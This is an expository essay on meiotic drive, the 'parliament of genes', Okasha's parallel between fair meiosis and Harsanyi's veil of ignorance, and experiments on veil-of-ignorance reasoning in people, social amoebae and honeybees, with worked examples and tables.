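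Eshel's argument has gaps. Veller points out that linked genes can also restore fairness, and that selection on them to do so is often stronger than on unlinked genes. Suppose a driver gets into a fraction (1 + δ)/2 of an organism's gametes, where δ measures the strength of the drive. In the simplest version of Veller's model, which has no crossing over, a suppressor is more likely to come from another chromosome only if the species has more than 1 + 1/(2δ) chromosome pairs. For a driver that gets into two-thirds of the gametes, δ is a third and three pairs are enough. For one that gets into 52.5%, δ is 0.05 and at least twelve pairs are needed. If suppression lowers the organism's fitness, the balance shifts further towards linked genes. The driver's neighbours, which Veller calls its "party", may then be responsible for suppression that others had credited to the parliament.

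Úbeda and Haig question Eshel's assumption that a modifier has the same effect in males and females. They reviewed known drive systems and could not find one that worked identically in both. Without that assumption, fair meiosis can be unstable. Suppose Aa organisms leave 10 gametes while AA and aa organisms leave 8. Under fair meiosis, with equal numbers of each variant, half the population is Aa and average output is 9. Now suppose males put only A into their sperm and females put only a into their eggs. Every offspring is then Aa, and average output rises to 10.

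Fair meiosis is not group-optimal in this case, and unlinked modifiers that replace it can evolve. Selection in the parliament of genes favors output, and favors fairness only where fairness raises output. Úbeda and Haig found that the one-sided arrangement, once established, would resist further unlinked modifiers, yet it is rare in nature. They concluded that it was still unclear why fair meiosis is ubiquitous.

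### Two copies of the same variant

Fair inheritance makes no difference in an AA organism. All 8 of its gametes carry A, whichever chromosome each received. Even if one of the two chromosomes ended up in 7 of the 8, there would still be 8 copies of A. Natural selection on this gene depends on how many copies of each variant there are, so replacing one A with another has no effect on it.

When meiosis is fair, A and a both do best by raising the organism's output, although either would gain from a bias in its own favor. Two copies of A do best by raising output even when meiosis is unfair, because they are the same variant. This would hold even if it were certain which copy would be passed on. It applies only to the gene in question, since the two chromosomes may well have different variants of a nearby gene, and those variants could still compete.

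Agreement of this kind also does not prevent harm. Once the A in the worked example has taken over, every organism is AA and no variants of the gene are in conflict, but output is stuck at 8. A suppressor such as M is useless by then because it acts only in Aa organisms. Veller notes that a suppressor has only a limited time to establish itself while a driver is taking over.

### From chromosomes to groups in general

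In 1978 the biologists Richard Alexander and Gerald Borgia joined Leigh in suggesting that repressing competition within groups might matter at many levels of life. Alexander later argued that human laws and customs that limit competition within a society spread because they helped that society defeat its rivals. In his account, a rule of one wife per man evens out the chances of having children among the young men the group relies on to fight. This history is speculative, and it holds only if conflict between groups was frequent and decisive.

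According to Frank, the general idea made little progress at the time because meiosis was the only convincing example. Other examples appeared in the 1980s. Early in development, for instance, many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm, which stops the body's other cell lines from competing for a place among them.

Frank's paper of 2003 expresses what such cases have in common in a model of a group whose members compete for its resources. One term in the model gives a member's share, where 1 is the average:

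share = ā + (1 − ā) × z/z̄

Here z is how competitive the member is, z̄ is the average competitiveness in its group, and ā is the extent to which the group represses competition, from 0 to 1. The group divides a fraction ā of its resources equally, and members get the rest in proportion to how hard they compete. A member that is twice as competitive as average gets a share of 2 when there is no repression, 1.5 when ā is 0.5, and 1.1 when ā is 0.9. When ā is 1, the share is 1 whatever the member does. Leaving aside the costs of competing and of repressing others, a member's success is its share multiplied by the group's success, so a member whose share is fixed can do better only by improving the group's success.

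The formula fits the driving variant, A, in the worked example. Two copies sharing 9 gametes get an average of 4.5 each, so A's 6 gametes under drive give it a relative share of 6/4.5, or 4/3. If the other genes repressed two-thirds of the competition, that share would fall to 2/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 10/9, or 5 gametes, which is the point at which A stops spreading.

A formula for shares doesn't explain who represses competition. Frank's earlier paper, *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (1995), argued that complex groups need their members to police one another, because the self-restraint that evolves among relatives is not enough. But policing has to benefit those who do it. Many animals and plants carry microbes that compete to be passed on to new hosts. If a host randomised which microbes were passed on, the microbes would eventually evolve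 to compete less, and hosts in general would benefit. But the host that does the randomising gains nothing immediately, so selection may never favour it. Selection can more easily favour an unlinked suppressor of meiotic drive, because its carriers' offspring benefit in the next generation.

Repression can also evolve without making the group more productive. Honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers. Frank's explanation is that the queen mates with many males, so workers are more closely related to her sons than to other workers' sons. Eating the eggs leaves workers with more closely related males, whether or not the colony produces more males.

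### Genes outside the lottery

Some genes do not take part in the even draw between paired chromosomes. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have a few genes of their own, and in most animals only mothers pass them on. A mitochondrial variant that reduced male fertility could therefore spread if it gave females even a slight advantage, although males would pass on fewer of their chromosomal genes. *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive* gives mitochondrial and chromosomal genes as a typical case of conflict within one individual, because they are inherited differently.

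Presgraves and colleagues describe several others. Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, so they do not have to rely on one even chance per gamete. At least about 15% of species with complex cells have extra, nonessential "B" chromosomes, some of which persist by moving preferentially into the egg.

When a male makes sperm, the X and Y chromosomes take part in a draw that also decides the sex of the offspring. In the fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X called *Dox* disrupts sperm that carry a Y, so more than 80% of an affected male's offspring are daughters. The X and Y do not cross over with each other, so shuffling cannot separate a sperm-killing gene on the X from whatever protects the X against it.

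### How well suppression works

Scott and West modelled the parliament of genes in detail in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (2019). They considered drivers that gain by distorting a trait of the organism, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. In their main model, a suppressor spreads if it harms the organism less than the distortion does. Weak distorters escape suppression but do little damage, while strong ones are suppressed, usually faster the stronger they are. Selection also tends to make distorters stronger over time, which makes them more likely to be suppressed. These results give some support to treating organisms as if they had a single purpose, but they don't directly cover SD, which Scott and West exclude because it gains by damaging rival sperm and not by altering a trait.

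Chang and colleagues tested SD in strains descended from wild flies in North Carolina. SD is found worldwide but makes up less than 10% of the relevant chromosomes in each population, and one possible reason was that most other chromosomes had lost the sensitive target. They had not, since only 2 of the 90 strains appeared to lack it. The researchers then crossed the strains with flies carrying a strong version of SD, which reaches all of a male's offspring if nothing suppresses it. In 74 of the 88 sensitive strains, it reached fewer than 90%. (The paper's abstract gives a more modest count of strains with suppressors, 52 of 90.)

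The harm SD does to its carriers helps explain why it is rare, and suppressors are common enough to help explain this too. But suppressors are also common in a Texan population that has no SD. Some may have spread for other reasons and happened to block SD, or they may be left over from an earlier invasion by SD.

Presgraves and colleagues know of no established suppressor of two other drivers, the *t*-haplotype in mice and Sex Ratio in the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, although both seem to be ancient and biologists have searched extensively. They say it is unclear why suppressors evolve so readily against some drivers and not others. *Ancient gene drives* suggests that some drivers have remained at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years. Harm to organisms with two copies can limit a driver's spread, as in the example where AA organisms left 4 gametes, but the population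 continues to suffer that harm.

Nobody knows how common drive is. It is easy to miss when it is weak or suppressed, or when it affects no visible trait, and Presgraves and colleagues expect biologists to find much more of it. A driver that has spread through the whole population is especially hard to detect, because every organism then has two copies and inheritance looks fair.

Suppressors can also break the rule of equal inheritance that they help to restore. Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders (2018), in *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry*, found a gene in fission yeast that makes an antidote to another gene's poison. The suppressor rescues only the spores that inherit it, so it weakens the driver's advantage but also ends up in more than half of the survivors.

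## The exact parallel between genes and the impartial observer, 2000 to 2013

Leigh explained in 1971 how fair meiosis gives genes a common interest, but the earliest comparison with Rawls and Harsanyi that Okasha cites is a passing one in Haig and Bergstrom's *Multiple Mating, Sperm Competition, and Meiotic Drive* (1995). Haig and Bergstrom were writing about rivalry among the sperm of a single male. They argued that selection favours genes in the male that suppress this rivalry, which may be why sperm depend largely on the father's full set of genes rather than the half-set each one carries. A variant that can't affect how well its own sperm performs has little means of outcompeting the male's other sperm.

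The zoologist Ridley turned the remark into an argument in *Mendel's demon* (2000), comparing genes with the people in Rawls's original position and concluding that Rawls's mechanism "applies more powerfully to genes than it does to human beings". Frank (2003) traced the comparison back to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", but saw little to gain from working out how closely the philosophers had anticipated the biology.

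Okasha worked out the parallel in 2012. He thought Ridley's conclusion was right if one replaced Rawls with Harsanyi, and he had a theorem to support this view.

### Genes as members of a society

Okasha treats an organism as a society and its gene variants as the members. For example, an Aa organism has two variants of one gene, A and a, and can leave up to three successful gametes. A social alternative is a list of those gametes in order, so AAa means that the first two carry A and the third carries a. There are 15 possible lists, including the empty one.

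Each variant ranks the lists by how many copies of itself they contain, and the organism ranks them by their length. As before, a variant "prefers" a list when natural selection would lead it to bring that list about if it could. The organism is indifferent between AAa and aaa, since both contain three gametes, but A prefers the first and a prefers the second. A also prefers Aa to aaa, because one copy is better than none, even though the organism leaves fewer gametes. If A could choose the list, it could easily harm the organism.

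Meiosis doesn't let either variant choose. When it is fair, it in effect tosses a separate coin for each gamete. An organism that leaves two gametes is then equally likely to produce AA, Aa, aA or aa. Okasha values a lottery by the average number of copies it yields, so its value to A is

¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 1.

The sum for a has the same terms in reverse order, and the lottery's value for the organism is 2. With one gamete, the value is ½ for each variant and 1 for the organism. The two variants have different rankings of particular lists, but if the only options are fair lotteries, more gametes are better for both variants and for the organism.

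### Two ways of leaving it to chance

This differs slightly from Harsanyi's argument. Harsanyi's observer considers a definite outcome without knowing who they will be in it. A gene variant is definitely A or definitely a, and chance decides the outcome. Okasha's Proposition 1 shows that both arrangements lead to the same ranking.

With the list aaa, the observer has an even chance of being A, which has no copies, or a, which has three. The list is therefore worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5 to the observer.

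Variant A is behind the genetic veil. Under fair meiosis, an organism that leaves three gametes is equally likely to produce any of eight lists, from AAA to aaa, and A cannot change those odds. Okasha therefore assigns aaa the same value for A as the lottery over all eight lists. One list contains no copies of A, three contain one, three contain two and one contains three. The average number of copies is (0 + 3 + 6 + 3)/8, which is also 1.5.

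The general proof is just as short. Suppose a list has N gametes, of which k carry A.

- The observer has an even chance of being A, with k copies, or a, with N − k. The average is ½k + ½(N − k) = N/2.
- Behind the genetic veil, each of the N gametes has a 50% chance of carrying A, so A expects N/2 copies. So does a.

The observer and both variants therefore rank the lists by N/2, which is the organism's own ranking.

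| List | Copies of A | Copies of a | Organism's total | Value to the observer | Value to either variant behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aa | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| aa | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AAa | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| aaa | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The algebra is trivial, since both procedures just divide N by two. But the proposition does show that it makes no difference here whether chance decides who you are or what you get.

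Harsanyi's method is more general than Okasha's, which requires outcomes made up of countable things, such as gametes. Harsanyi's works for outcomes of any kind, including ones where it is unclear what swapping two people's shares would mean.

### Why the standard objections to Harsanyi don't apply to genes

Sen and Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities were only one of many sets of numbers that could represent the same preferences. In Okasha's model, the ranking is derived from the numbers. For variant A, AAa ranks above aaa because A leaves two copies in the first list and none in the second. Replacing the number of copies with its square root would keep the ranking of the lists, but the new numbers would no longer count anything that selection acts on.

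Comparisons between members are also easy with genes, because two copies of A and two copies of a are the same number of copies. Mongin's banker and shoemaker, by contrast, could know all the facts and still disagree about whose life was better.

Okasha adapts Weymark's own repair of the theorem, which relied on the doubtful assumption that the well-being of a lottery is the average of the well-being it might bring. The corresponding assumption about genes has some support, because selection in a large population favours the variant with the highest average number of copies if the risks are independent.

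Okasha's example of an independent risk is a type of organism whose members each leave 1 or 3 offspring, with a separate coin toss for each organism. In a large population about half will get 3, so the type reliably averages close to 2 offspring per organism. If one toss instead decides for all of them, as a good or bad summer might, the type multiplies by 1 × 3 = 3 over one bad generation and one good one. A type that always left 1.8 would multiply by 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 over the same two generations, despite its lower average. Over many generations, selection on shared risks favours the types that the cautious chooser who averages logarithms would pick.

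Meiosis involves the first kind of risk. If one Aa organism happens to put A into all its gametes, the odds for the next one are unchanged. Okasha limits the claim to uncertainty about which variants the gametes carry. It doesn't cover the number of gametes, which may well depend on the weather.

None of this makes Harsanyi's argument about people sound, and Okasha says that Sen and Weymark were probably right to criticize it. The theorem works for genes because it uses copies in place of well-being, and copies are much easier to count and average. The genetic version also doesn't need Harsanyi's ethical postulate that society should follow the observer, because the organism's ranking is its total output of gametes.

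### Why Harsanyi and not Rawls

Ridley discussed only Rawls, but genes behind the veil do not follow Rawls's rule, maximin, which judges lotteries by their worst outcome. If A followed it, the number of gametes the organism left would make no difference. The worst outcome for A is that every gamete carries a, whether there are two gametes or a thousand. That is extremely unlikely with a thousand, but maximin ignores probabilities, so both lotteries would be worth 0.

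One could instead apply maximin to the members of the society by comparing the worst-off variant in each list. This ranks Aa above aaa, because the worse-off variant gets one copy instead of none. But under fair meiosis, an organism that leaves three gametes gives each variant an average of 1.5 copies, compared with 1 for an organism that leaves two, so selection favours leaving three, which is also Harsanyi's answer.

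This is because the risks are independent. A person gets one life and can reasonably worry about how bad it might be. A genetic variant has copies in many organisms, each facing its own risks, so bad luck in one is offset by good luck in another. Harsanyi had to assume that his observer would care only about the average, whereas for a common variant in a large population, the actual outcome is very close to the average.

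### One coin or many

A single coin toss could also decide whether all of an Aa organism's gametes carry A or all carry a. With two gametes, A would have an even chance of 2 copies or 0. The average is still 1, so A and a would both still do better if the organism left more gametes.

Okasha calls a lottery symmetric if swapping every A for an a, and every a for an A, leaves it unchanged. The single coin is symmetric, and he notes that Proposition 1 would hold for any symmetric lottery with the right number of gametes. A single coin would therefore align the variants' interests as well as a coin for each gamete does. Okasha says he doesn't know why separate coins evolved. Separate tosses may be the simplest way to give equal chances, or independence between gametes may have some other advantage.

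The first suggestion looks plausible given how meiosis works. When an Aa cell divides, two of its four products normally carry A and two carry a. A single toss for the whole organism would require coordinating many separate divisions or discarding half of their products.

Okasha's analysis also hints at an advantage of separate coins, though he does not develop it. With one coin, anything that reveals which variant is in the first gamete reveals which is in all the others. The losing variant would then gain nothing from any further gametes the organism left. If its effects could depend on the result of the toss, selection would no longer favour its helping. It would be in the same position as the divider who has seen the coin land. With separate coins, each future gamete gives both variants another even chance, so the veil doesn't lift while the organism can still reproduce. But this is a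 conjecture, and it matters only if genes could respond to the toss.

### Which kind of shuffling matters

Meiosis leaves two things to chance: which chromosome of each pair enters a gamete, and which variants of different genes are inherited together, since crossing over reshuffles them. Ridley thought the analogy with Rawls worked best for the second, but Okasha thinks it works only for the first, with one exception.

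In Harsanyi's argument, the observer behind the veil doesn't know which member of society they will be. They may also be unsure what the other members are like, but this doesn't affect the decision. Crossing over makes it uncertain which other genes a gene will be inherited with. This uncertainty helps to break up drive systems, but nothing in Harsanyi's argument corresponds to it.

Okasha connects the dispute to a distinction biologists make between how a trait works and why selection favoured it. Crossing over helps keep meiosis fair, and the benefit of fairness is that equal chances align the variants' interests with the organism's. He adds that selection on organisms will therefore tend to produce fair meiosis. This claim is less secure, because in the case Úbeda and Haig described, one-sided inheritance gave the organisms a higher output than fair inheritance did. The parallel with Harsanyi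 still holds, because it is about what follows once meiosis is fair and doesn't depend on how it became fair.

In a footnote prompted by an anonymous referee, Okasha accepts that his criticism doesn't apply to "sister killers", which Ridley had also discussed, following Haig and Grafen. These genes attack the neighbouring gamete after a cell divides and, because of crossing over, may destroy copies of themselves. A sister killer has no information about where its own copies are, which is much closer to not knowing who one will be.

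Ridley's kind of randomness has a political counterpart, though not the one Rawls described. *Meiosis solved the problem of gerrymandering* (2022) proposes that randomising algorithms should frequently redraw the boundaries of voting districts, so that politicians can't arrange them to their own advantage. A party then couldn't predict which voters would share a district, much as a gene's neighbours are unpredictable. In both cases the shuffling makes it harder to cheat, but does not by itself give anyone an equal share.

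### Skyrms's Darwinian veil

The philosopher Brian Skyrms had used the phrase "Darwinian veil of ignorance" for something else, in work from 1994 and in the book *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Okasha mentions it only to set it aside, because it has nothing in particular to do with Mendelian genetics. In Skyrms's case, selection acts on strategies before anyone has been assigned a role. An animal inherits a strategy for both sides of an encounter, such as owner and intruder, and may end up on either. A strategy's success under selection therefore depends on how it does across all the roles.

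This can lead to the opposite result from the earlier case, in which the party had to pick a rule before the coin toss, even though the two sound alike. Suppose animals meet in pairs and a coin toss decides which one divides. As before, a divider that takes gets 10 and leaves the other with 0, while a divider that shares leaves each with 6. Each animal inherits a rule, either "take" or "share", that it follows when it divides.

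If pairs form at random, both types do equally well when the other animal divides. When they do the dividing, takers get 10 and sharers get 6. Since each animal divides half the time, takers average 2 more than sharers, however common sharing is. Taking spreads until every animal takes, and the average payoff falls from 6 to 5. The veil doesn't prevent this, even though every animal always has an exactly equal chance of each role, because an animal's rule governs only its own conduct.

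The result changes if animals with the same rule tend to meet. Suppose that kinship or some other sorting matches animals with the same rule in a fraction m of pairs, and the rest form at random. A sharer's partner is then more likely to share as well, which raises the sharer's average lead by 3m, to 3m − 2, so sharing spreads when m is above two-thirds. Such correlation was a large part of Skyrms's explanation of how cooperation evolves.

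Fair meiosis is a stronger constraint than Skyrms's veil, which leaves every animal free to take the whole 10 when its turn comes. Fair meiosis fixes each variant's average share of the organism's gametes, so neither variant can gain at the other's expense within that organism.

### Can a gene be ignorant?

Genes have no knowledge, whether or not meiosis is fair. The sperm-killing SD chromosome is as ignorant, in the ordinary sense, as any other piece of DNA, yet it gets into nearly all of a male's working sperm. So "ignorance" may be only a metaphor for the fact that a variant can't change its share of the gametes.

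Okasha has a good answer to part of this objection, since one can restate a gene's "preferences" entirely in terms of what selection would favour, but the word "ignorant" has to be restated separately.

On a definition of information that fits the biology, a variant has information about something if the variant's effects can depend on that thing. The SD system has such information because its poison falls mostly on sperm without SD, and crossing over can remove that information. "Ignorance" here does seem to be more than a metaphor, since it refers to the absence of a correlation that a gene could otherwise have exploited.

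It is less clear that ignorance is what aligns the variants' interests. Martens (2013) argued in *Randomization and the alignment of biological interests* that in biology the lottery need not even be fair. On this view, randomisation matters because it can take away the members' control over the outcomes they "desire". When it does, their interests can align under the right conditions, even if the lottery strongly favours one of them.

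For example, suppose meiosis always puts A into two-thirds of the gametes of an Aa organism, and neither variant can change that share. If the organism's output rises from 9 gametes to 10, the average number carrying A rises from 6 to 6⅔, and the average number carrying a rises from 3 to 3⅓. Both variants gain, although A gains twice as much.

In the original coin example, by contrast, an unfair coin caused disagreement because the favoured party's share of the total depended on which rule the parties adopted. A fixed share of any size prevents this disagreement.

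The driving variant from the earlier example shows a limit to Martens's point. That variant also got 6 gametes out of 9, and it spread although it lowered its carriers' output, because one variant produced both the bias and the harm. Fixing the bias at two-thirds would not have stopped it. Selection would, however, favour a later version of A that kept the bias and did no harm. A lopsided lottery can therefore align interests once it is in place, but it doesn't protect the organism against the variant that made it lopsided.

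One can go further than Martens and remove chance altogether. If an organism put A and a into its successful gametes strictly in turn, each variant would get exactly half of any even number of them. There would be no uncertainty about the shares, yet each variant would still do best when the organism left more gametes. The common interest among genes therefore comes from the fixed share. Ignorance is one way to fix that share, and it is the only way for Harsanyi's observer, who would otherwise choose the society that suited them.

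Taking turns would have a serious weakness, though. If every second gamete reliably carried the rival, a variant could harm its rival just by damaging every second gamete. When the draw is unpredictable, a variant can target its rival only if, like SD, it can detect which gametes carry the rival.

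## Tests of ignorance and fairness in animals and people, 1987 to 2023

Harsanyi expected people behind the veil of ignorance to choose the highest average welfare, and Rawls expected them to choose the arrangement whose worst position was best, but neither ran an experiment. Others have since tested these predictions on people, usually with small sums of real money. Biologists have also studied animals that cannot tell which young are their own or what role they will have in a group, and what happens when such animals can tell.

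### Groups choosing an income distribution

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, had groups of students choose a rule for distributing income before they knew which income they would get. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, brought together 98 experiments of this kind from universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

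The students worked in groups of five and began by reading about four principles. The table shows what each principle would select in one of the sample problems. (The averages assume that the problem's five income classes are equally large, which the problem itself left open.)

| Distribution | Highest income | Lowest income | Average | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 | Highest average |
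| 2 | $28,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 | Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 between top and bottom |
| 3 | $31,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 | Highest average with a floor of $13,000 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 | Highest floor (Rawls) |

In most of the experiments, each student then picked principles alone in four practice rounds, drawing a slip from a bag each time to find out their income class. They earned $1 for every $10,000 of income, and the slip also showed what they would have earned under the other principles. After that, the group discussed the principles for about 25 minutes on average and tried to agree on one by unanimous secret ballot. If they agreed, the experimenters drew a distribution that fitted the principle and assigned the members to income classes at random. If they didn't, the experimenters drew from all the distributions.

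All but seven of the 83 groups that needed unanimity reached it. The seven were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had asked for a vote after only five minutes and accepted the first deadlock as final. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78% chose the highest average with a floor, and ten groups chose the highest average with no floor. Only one chose Rawls's principle, even though some groups had seen practice problems with much lower floors or had to divide up losses from a $40 credit instead of gains, and either change might have been expected to frighten people into protecting the worst position.

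The table suggests why. Moving from distribution 1 to distribution 3 raises the lowest income by $2,000 and lowers the average by only $400. Moving on to distribution 4 raises the lowest income by another $1,000 but lowers the average by $3,000. Most groups were willing to make the first trade but not the second. Their floors averaged between $10,000 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, and nearly $20,000 in Warsaw.

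Frohlich and Oppenheimer count these results as evidence against both Harsanyi and Rawls. But the evidence against Harsanyi is weaker, because his chooser averages utility, not income. A chooser who values every doubling of income equally would pick distribution 3 from the table, as would a group with a $13,000 floor. So a cautious follower of Harsanyi could have voted with the majority.

What the students were being cautious about is less clear. The worst-paid student under distribution 4 would earn only 30 cents more than the worst-paid student under distribution 1. In the discussions, people talked about society and hardly mentioned the 30 cents. Some worried that the poor would starve without an income floor, and others that nobody would work if it were too high. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey also measured attitudes to risk, using the prices at which students would buy and sell lottery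 tickets. The only link they found was weak and the opposite of what one would expect, with the students who were more willing to take risks slightly keener on Rawls's principle.

### Living under the chosen rule

In 28 of the experiments, the students then worked for pay under a rule for sharing out their earnings. Eighteen groups chose their own rule before they knew what the work would be, and the experimenters imposed a floor on the other ten. The students corrected spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, at a rate of pay that rose steeply with the number of mistakes found. After each of three rounds, the experimenters taxed the better earners to bring the others up to the floor.

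Most students still favored the floor after they knew what it cost them. Of 105 students, 68 ranked it first before the work began and 66 did so at the end, and those who paid the taxes were about as satisfied afterwards as before. Average corrections per round rose from 5.8 to 7.0 in groups that had chosen their rule, compared with 5.7 to 6.0 in groups where the experimenters had imposed one. Much of this difference came from the students who received transfers, whose corrections rose from 3.7 to 5.4 under a chosen rule and fell from 3.2 to 3.1 under an imposed one.

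The groups with an imposed rule also had no discussion, so the benefit may have come from talking together rather than from choosing the rule. More importantly for the problem of keeping a bargain, nobody could break it, because the experimenters deducted the tax. People went on approving of the rule, which is easier than handing over the money unprompted.

### Separating caution from fairness

Someone who chooses a more equal society from behind the veil may be protecting themselves or may care about the others in it. Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, separated these motives by offering people the same gamble with and without another person involved. The full figures are in the working paper, which appeared in 2008 under the name Hörisch.

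At the University of Mannheim, 167 students decided how a "dictator" should divide 12 units of money with a "receiver". The receiver got only half a unit for each unit the dictator gave up. To split the money evenly, the dictator had to give up 8 units, which left each of them with 4 and reduced the total by a third.

Some students knew that they were the dictator. Others decided first and then had an even chance of being the dictator or the recipient, with another student in the other role. All the students also made decisions in a version with the same even chance but no second person, where the money for the empty role went to nobody.

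| Average number of units given up | Knowing they were the dictator | Behind the veil | Same gamble, no other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Women | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| All | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

If the dictator gives up x units, the payoffs are 12 − x and x/2, so a student behind the veil can expect 6 − x/4. A selfish student who looked only at expected payoff would give up nothing, which would also maximize the group's total payoff. Most students gave up something, and those behind the veil gave up more than twice as much as those who knew they were the dictator. The veil therefore made the division fairer but reduced the average total from about 11.2 units to 10.3.

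Caution explains most of the change. Students gave up 3.1 units when no one else was affected and 3.5 when a second person was present, a difference that could easily be chance across the whole sample. Comparing each student's two choices did reveal a difference, but it came from the women, who gave up more when a second person was present. Men seem to have treated the veil as little more than a gamble. The contrast between the sexes is uncertain because only 40 women chose behind the veil and the test for it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

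About 14% of students chose the even split behind the veil, compared with 4% when choosing only for themselves. This is weak support for Rawls, but a few people who took some risk when choosing for themselves chose complete equality when someone else was affected. That answers the common criticism that only an infinitely cautious person would follow his maximin rule.

### Lives, ventilators and an AI assistant

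The veil can also lead people to favour the larger total. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, asked people to consider a dilemma from behind the veil, then gave them the ordinary version, in which they no longer imagined being any of the people affected. Those who had done the exercise made more utilitarian choices. This happened with a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical one, a policy for self-driving cars, and a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity. Further tests ruled out the explanation that people had only been thinking about probabilities or other people's points of view.

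Attitudes to risk help explain the difference from the Mannheim result. Suppose that one death would save five people, and that you have an equal chance of being any of the six. You have a five-in-six chance of living if the one dies and a one-in-six chance if the five do. Because there is no outcome between living and dying, a cautious person and a bold one would both want the better chance of living, which is also the choice that saves more people. With money, a cautious person can accept a lower average in return for a higher minimum.

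In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues used the method during the COVID-19 pandemic to study whether people thought younger patients should come first when there are too few ventilators, a question in which participants had an obvious stake. In online samples of 414 and 1,276 people, participants who considered what they would want if they didn't know their age moved towards saving the young. The exercise reversed the view of older participants, who had been against this. They still knew their age, so an imaginary veil was enough to change what they said, though the choice was hypothetical.

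*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, by Weidinger and colleagues (2023), applied the veil to rules for an AI assistant. Across five studies with 2,508 participants, people chose whether the assistant should give priority to the worst-off members of a group or raise the group's total. In one version, they played a tree-harvesting game in which some players had dense woodland and others had very little. Helping the players with dense woodland produced more wood. People who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did, and they more often gave fairness as a reason. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position. Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the result.

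This seems to support Rawls more than the earlier experiments did, but the choice was narrower. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups could choose a high average with a guaranteed minimum. Someone who wanted both, but had to choose between helping the worst-off and raising the total, might well help the worst-off without wanting to maximise the minimum regardless of how much that lowered the total.

### Two kinds of ignorance in animals

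The people in these experiments knew the possible payoffs but, behind the veil, did not know which would be theirs. Some animals are in this position too, while others don't know how closely they are related to those around them. Queller and Strassmann give examples of both in *The veil of ignorance can favour biological cooperation*.

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* is an example of ignorance about payoffs. *Cooperation and conflict in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum*, by Medina, Shreenidhi and colleagues, describes how starving amoebae gather into a single body, with hardy spores on top of a stalk. The stalk cells die, and their deaths help the spores disperse. Suppose that a fifth of the cells end up in the stalk, that a spore has a 50% chance of reaching food, and that an amoeba on its own has a 20% chance. An amoeba that can't tell where it will end up has a 40%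 chance if it joins, so joining is worthwhile. An amoeba that could tell it would end up in the stalk would do better to stay away, unless enough of the spores were its relatives.

In nature, the cells that form a body together are often relatives, which makes it hard to tell how much their ignorance of their future roles matters. Strassmann and Queller, in *Evolution of Cooperation and Control of Cheating in a Social Microbe*, list the lottery-like assignment of roles as one of several limits on cheating, alongside high relatedness and the ability to recognise kin. The lottery does not remove all conflict. When unrelated strains mix, the combined body crawls more slowly and puts slightly less into its stalk.

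Honeybee workers don't seem able to tell full sisters from half-sisters. The queen mates with many males, so a colony has 17 or 20 paternal lines. Full sisters have a relatedness of 0.75 and half-sisters only 0.25, so a worker would spread her genes best by helping a full sister become the next queen. According to the article from Washington University in St. Louis, bees recognise one another by waxy chemicals on their bodies, which rub off as they feed and groom each other until the whole colony smells alike. Queller points out that if workers could recognise their full sisters, they would be waiting around the queen cells when they could be foraging.

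Nobody knows whether this shared smell evolved because it reduces conflict. It may have arisen for another reason and persisted because it was harmless or helpful. Bees do use the relevant information when they have it. For example, workers identify and eat eggs laid by other workers.

Genes can lose their veil of ignorance in a similar way. Chemical marks on some genes in a mammal embryo show which parent they came from, and without these marks a gene could not act differently according to its origin. A female mouse may carry pups by several males, so a father's genes benefit if his pups take more than their share of her resources, while the mother's genes benefit if all her pups survive. Many marked genes affect growth, and those from the father tend to increase what the embryo takes, while those from the mother tend to reduce it.

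### When ignorance of relatives lowers cooperation

These cases all suggest that animals cooperate more when they can't recognise their closest relatives. Faria and Gardner's model in *Does kin discrimination promote cooperation?* shows why this isn't a general rule. An animal that recognises relatives will help distant ones less and close ones more, so whether it cooperates more overall depends on which change is larger.

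Their model has groups whose members can put effort into cooperating. A member's success is

[(1 − x)/(1 − y)]^β × y,

where x is its own level of cooperation and y is the average in its group. The last term is the group's output, which rises with cooperation. The term in brackets gives the member's share of that output, which is larger if it cooperates less than the others. The number β sets how heavily cooperation costs a member its share. For a member half as selfish as its group's average, the share is 0.71 of the normal one when β is 0.5, but only 0.25 when β is 2.

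Now let everyone's level of cooperation be z, and suppose that one member raises its own slightly. It loses share at a rate of β/(1 − z). If its relatedness to the group is r, the group's average also rises by r for each unit of the member's increase, which restores βr/(1 − z) of the share and adds r/z through higher output. Selection stops favouring more cooperation when the gains and losses balance, which happens at

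z = r / [r + β(1 − r)].

If half the groups have a relatedness of 0.2 and half have 0.8, animals that can't tell which kind of group they are in evolve the level suited to the average, 0.5. Animals that can tell evolve a separate level for each kind.

| β | Level when relatedness is 0.2 | Level when relatedness is 0.8 | Average if animals can tell | Level if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
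| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

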